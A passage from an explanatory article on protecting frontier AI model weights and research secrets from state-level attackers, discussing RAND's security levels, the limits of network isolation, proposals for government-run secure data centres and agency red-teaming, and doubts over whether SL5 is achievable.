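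Each copy of the weights is another place to guard, and RAND gives OC4 attackers a more than 80 per cent chance of exploiting a less secure copy at an ordinary company. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests that most staff use the weights through restricted interfaces that can't release them. For commercial use, it recommends developing a sealed device, like those banks use for cryptographic keys, that would run a model without releasing its weights.

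The breach at the intelligence agencies offers some support for isolation. American agencies generally keep classified systems off the internet, and officials said the intruders did not reach any. But WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports that the breached system needed outside access because analysts used it to collect public information. Labs can't fully isolate the models they sell either, because customers need access to them.

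Isolation can fail as well. RAND estimates that an OC5 operation has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of gaining digital access to an isolated network, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for OC4. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control network had no internet connection. People can also carry data out of an isolated network. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to the American rules for top-secret material, yet the NSA and the CIA have both lost secret hacking tools while working under such rules.

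Nevo doubts that a lab could build an SL5 data centre alone. He proposes government-owned sites that companies would help to run, starting with small pilots that run finished models but don't train new ones. The full programme would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. These attacks would cover several routes that commercial testers leave out.

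Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't pay for this security themselves. A lab bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and a lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. The government could help, but the lab would have to show agencies its most serious weaknesses, and an agency that used a valuable zero-day in a test might not want to tell the lab how to fix the flaw.

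Keeping ideas secret would be even harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the top two levels of protection for algorithmic secrets may involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers who dislike those conditions could take what they know to a competitor.

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". The SL5 standard's drafters hope to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. One reason for optimism is that most of the individual measures already exist somewhere, in military sites or banks. Sceptics reply that nobody has combined them to protect thousands of chips from a state's top-priority operation while researchers keep changing the software and customers keep using the models. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could stop such an operation.

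Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. A site could fall short of SL5 and still stop the far more numerous OC4 attacks. Proving that a site stops OC5 attacks would be very difficult, because years without an alarm could also mean that intrusions went undetected.
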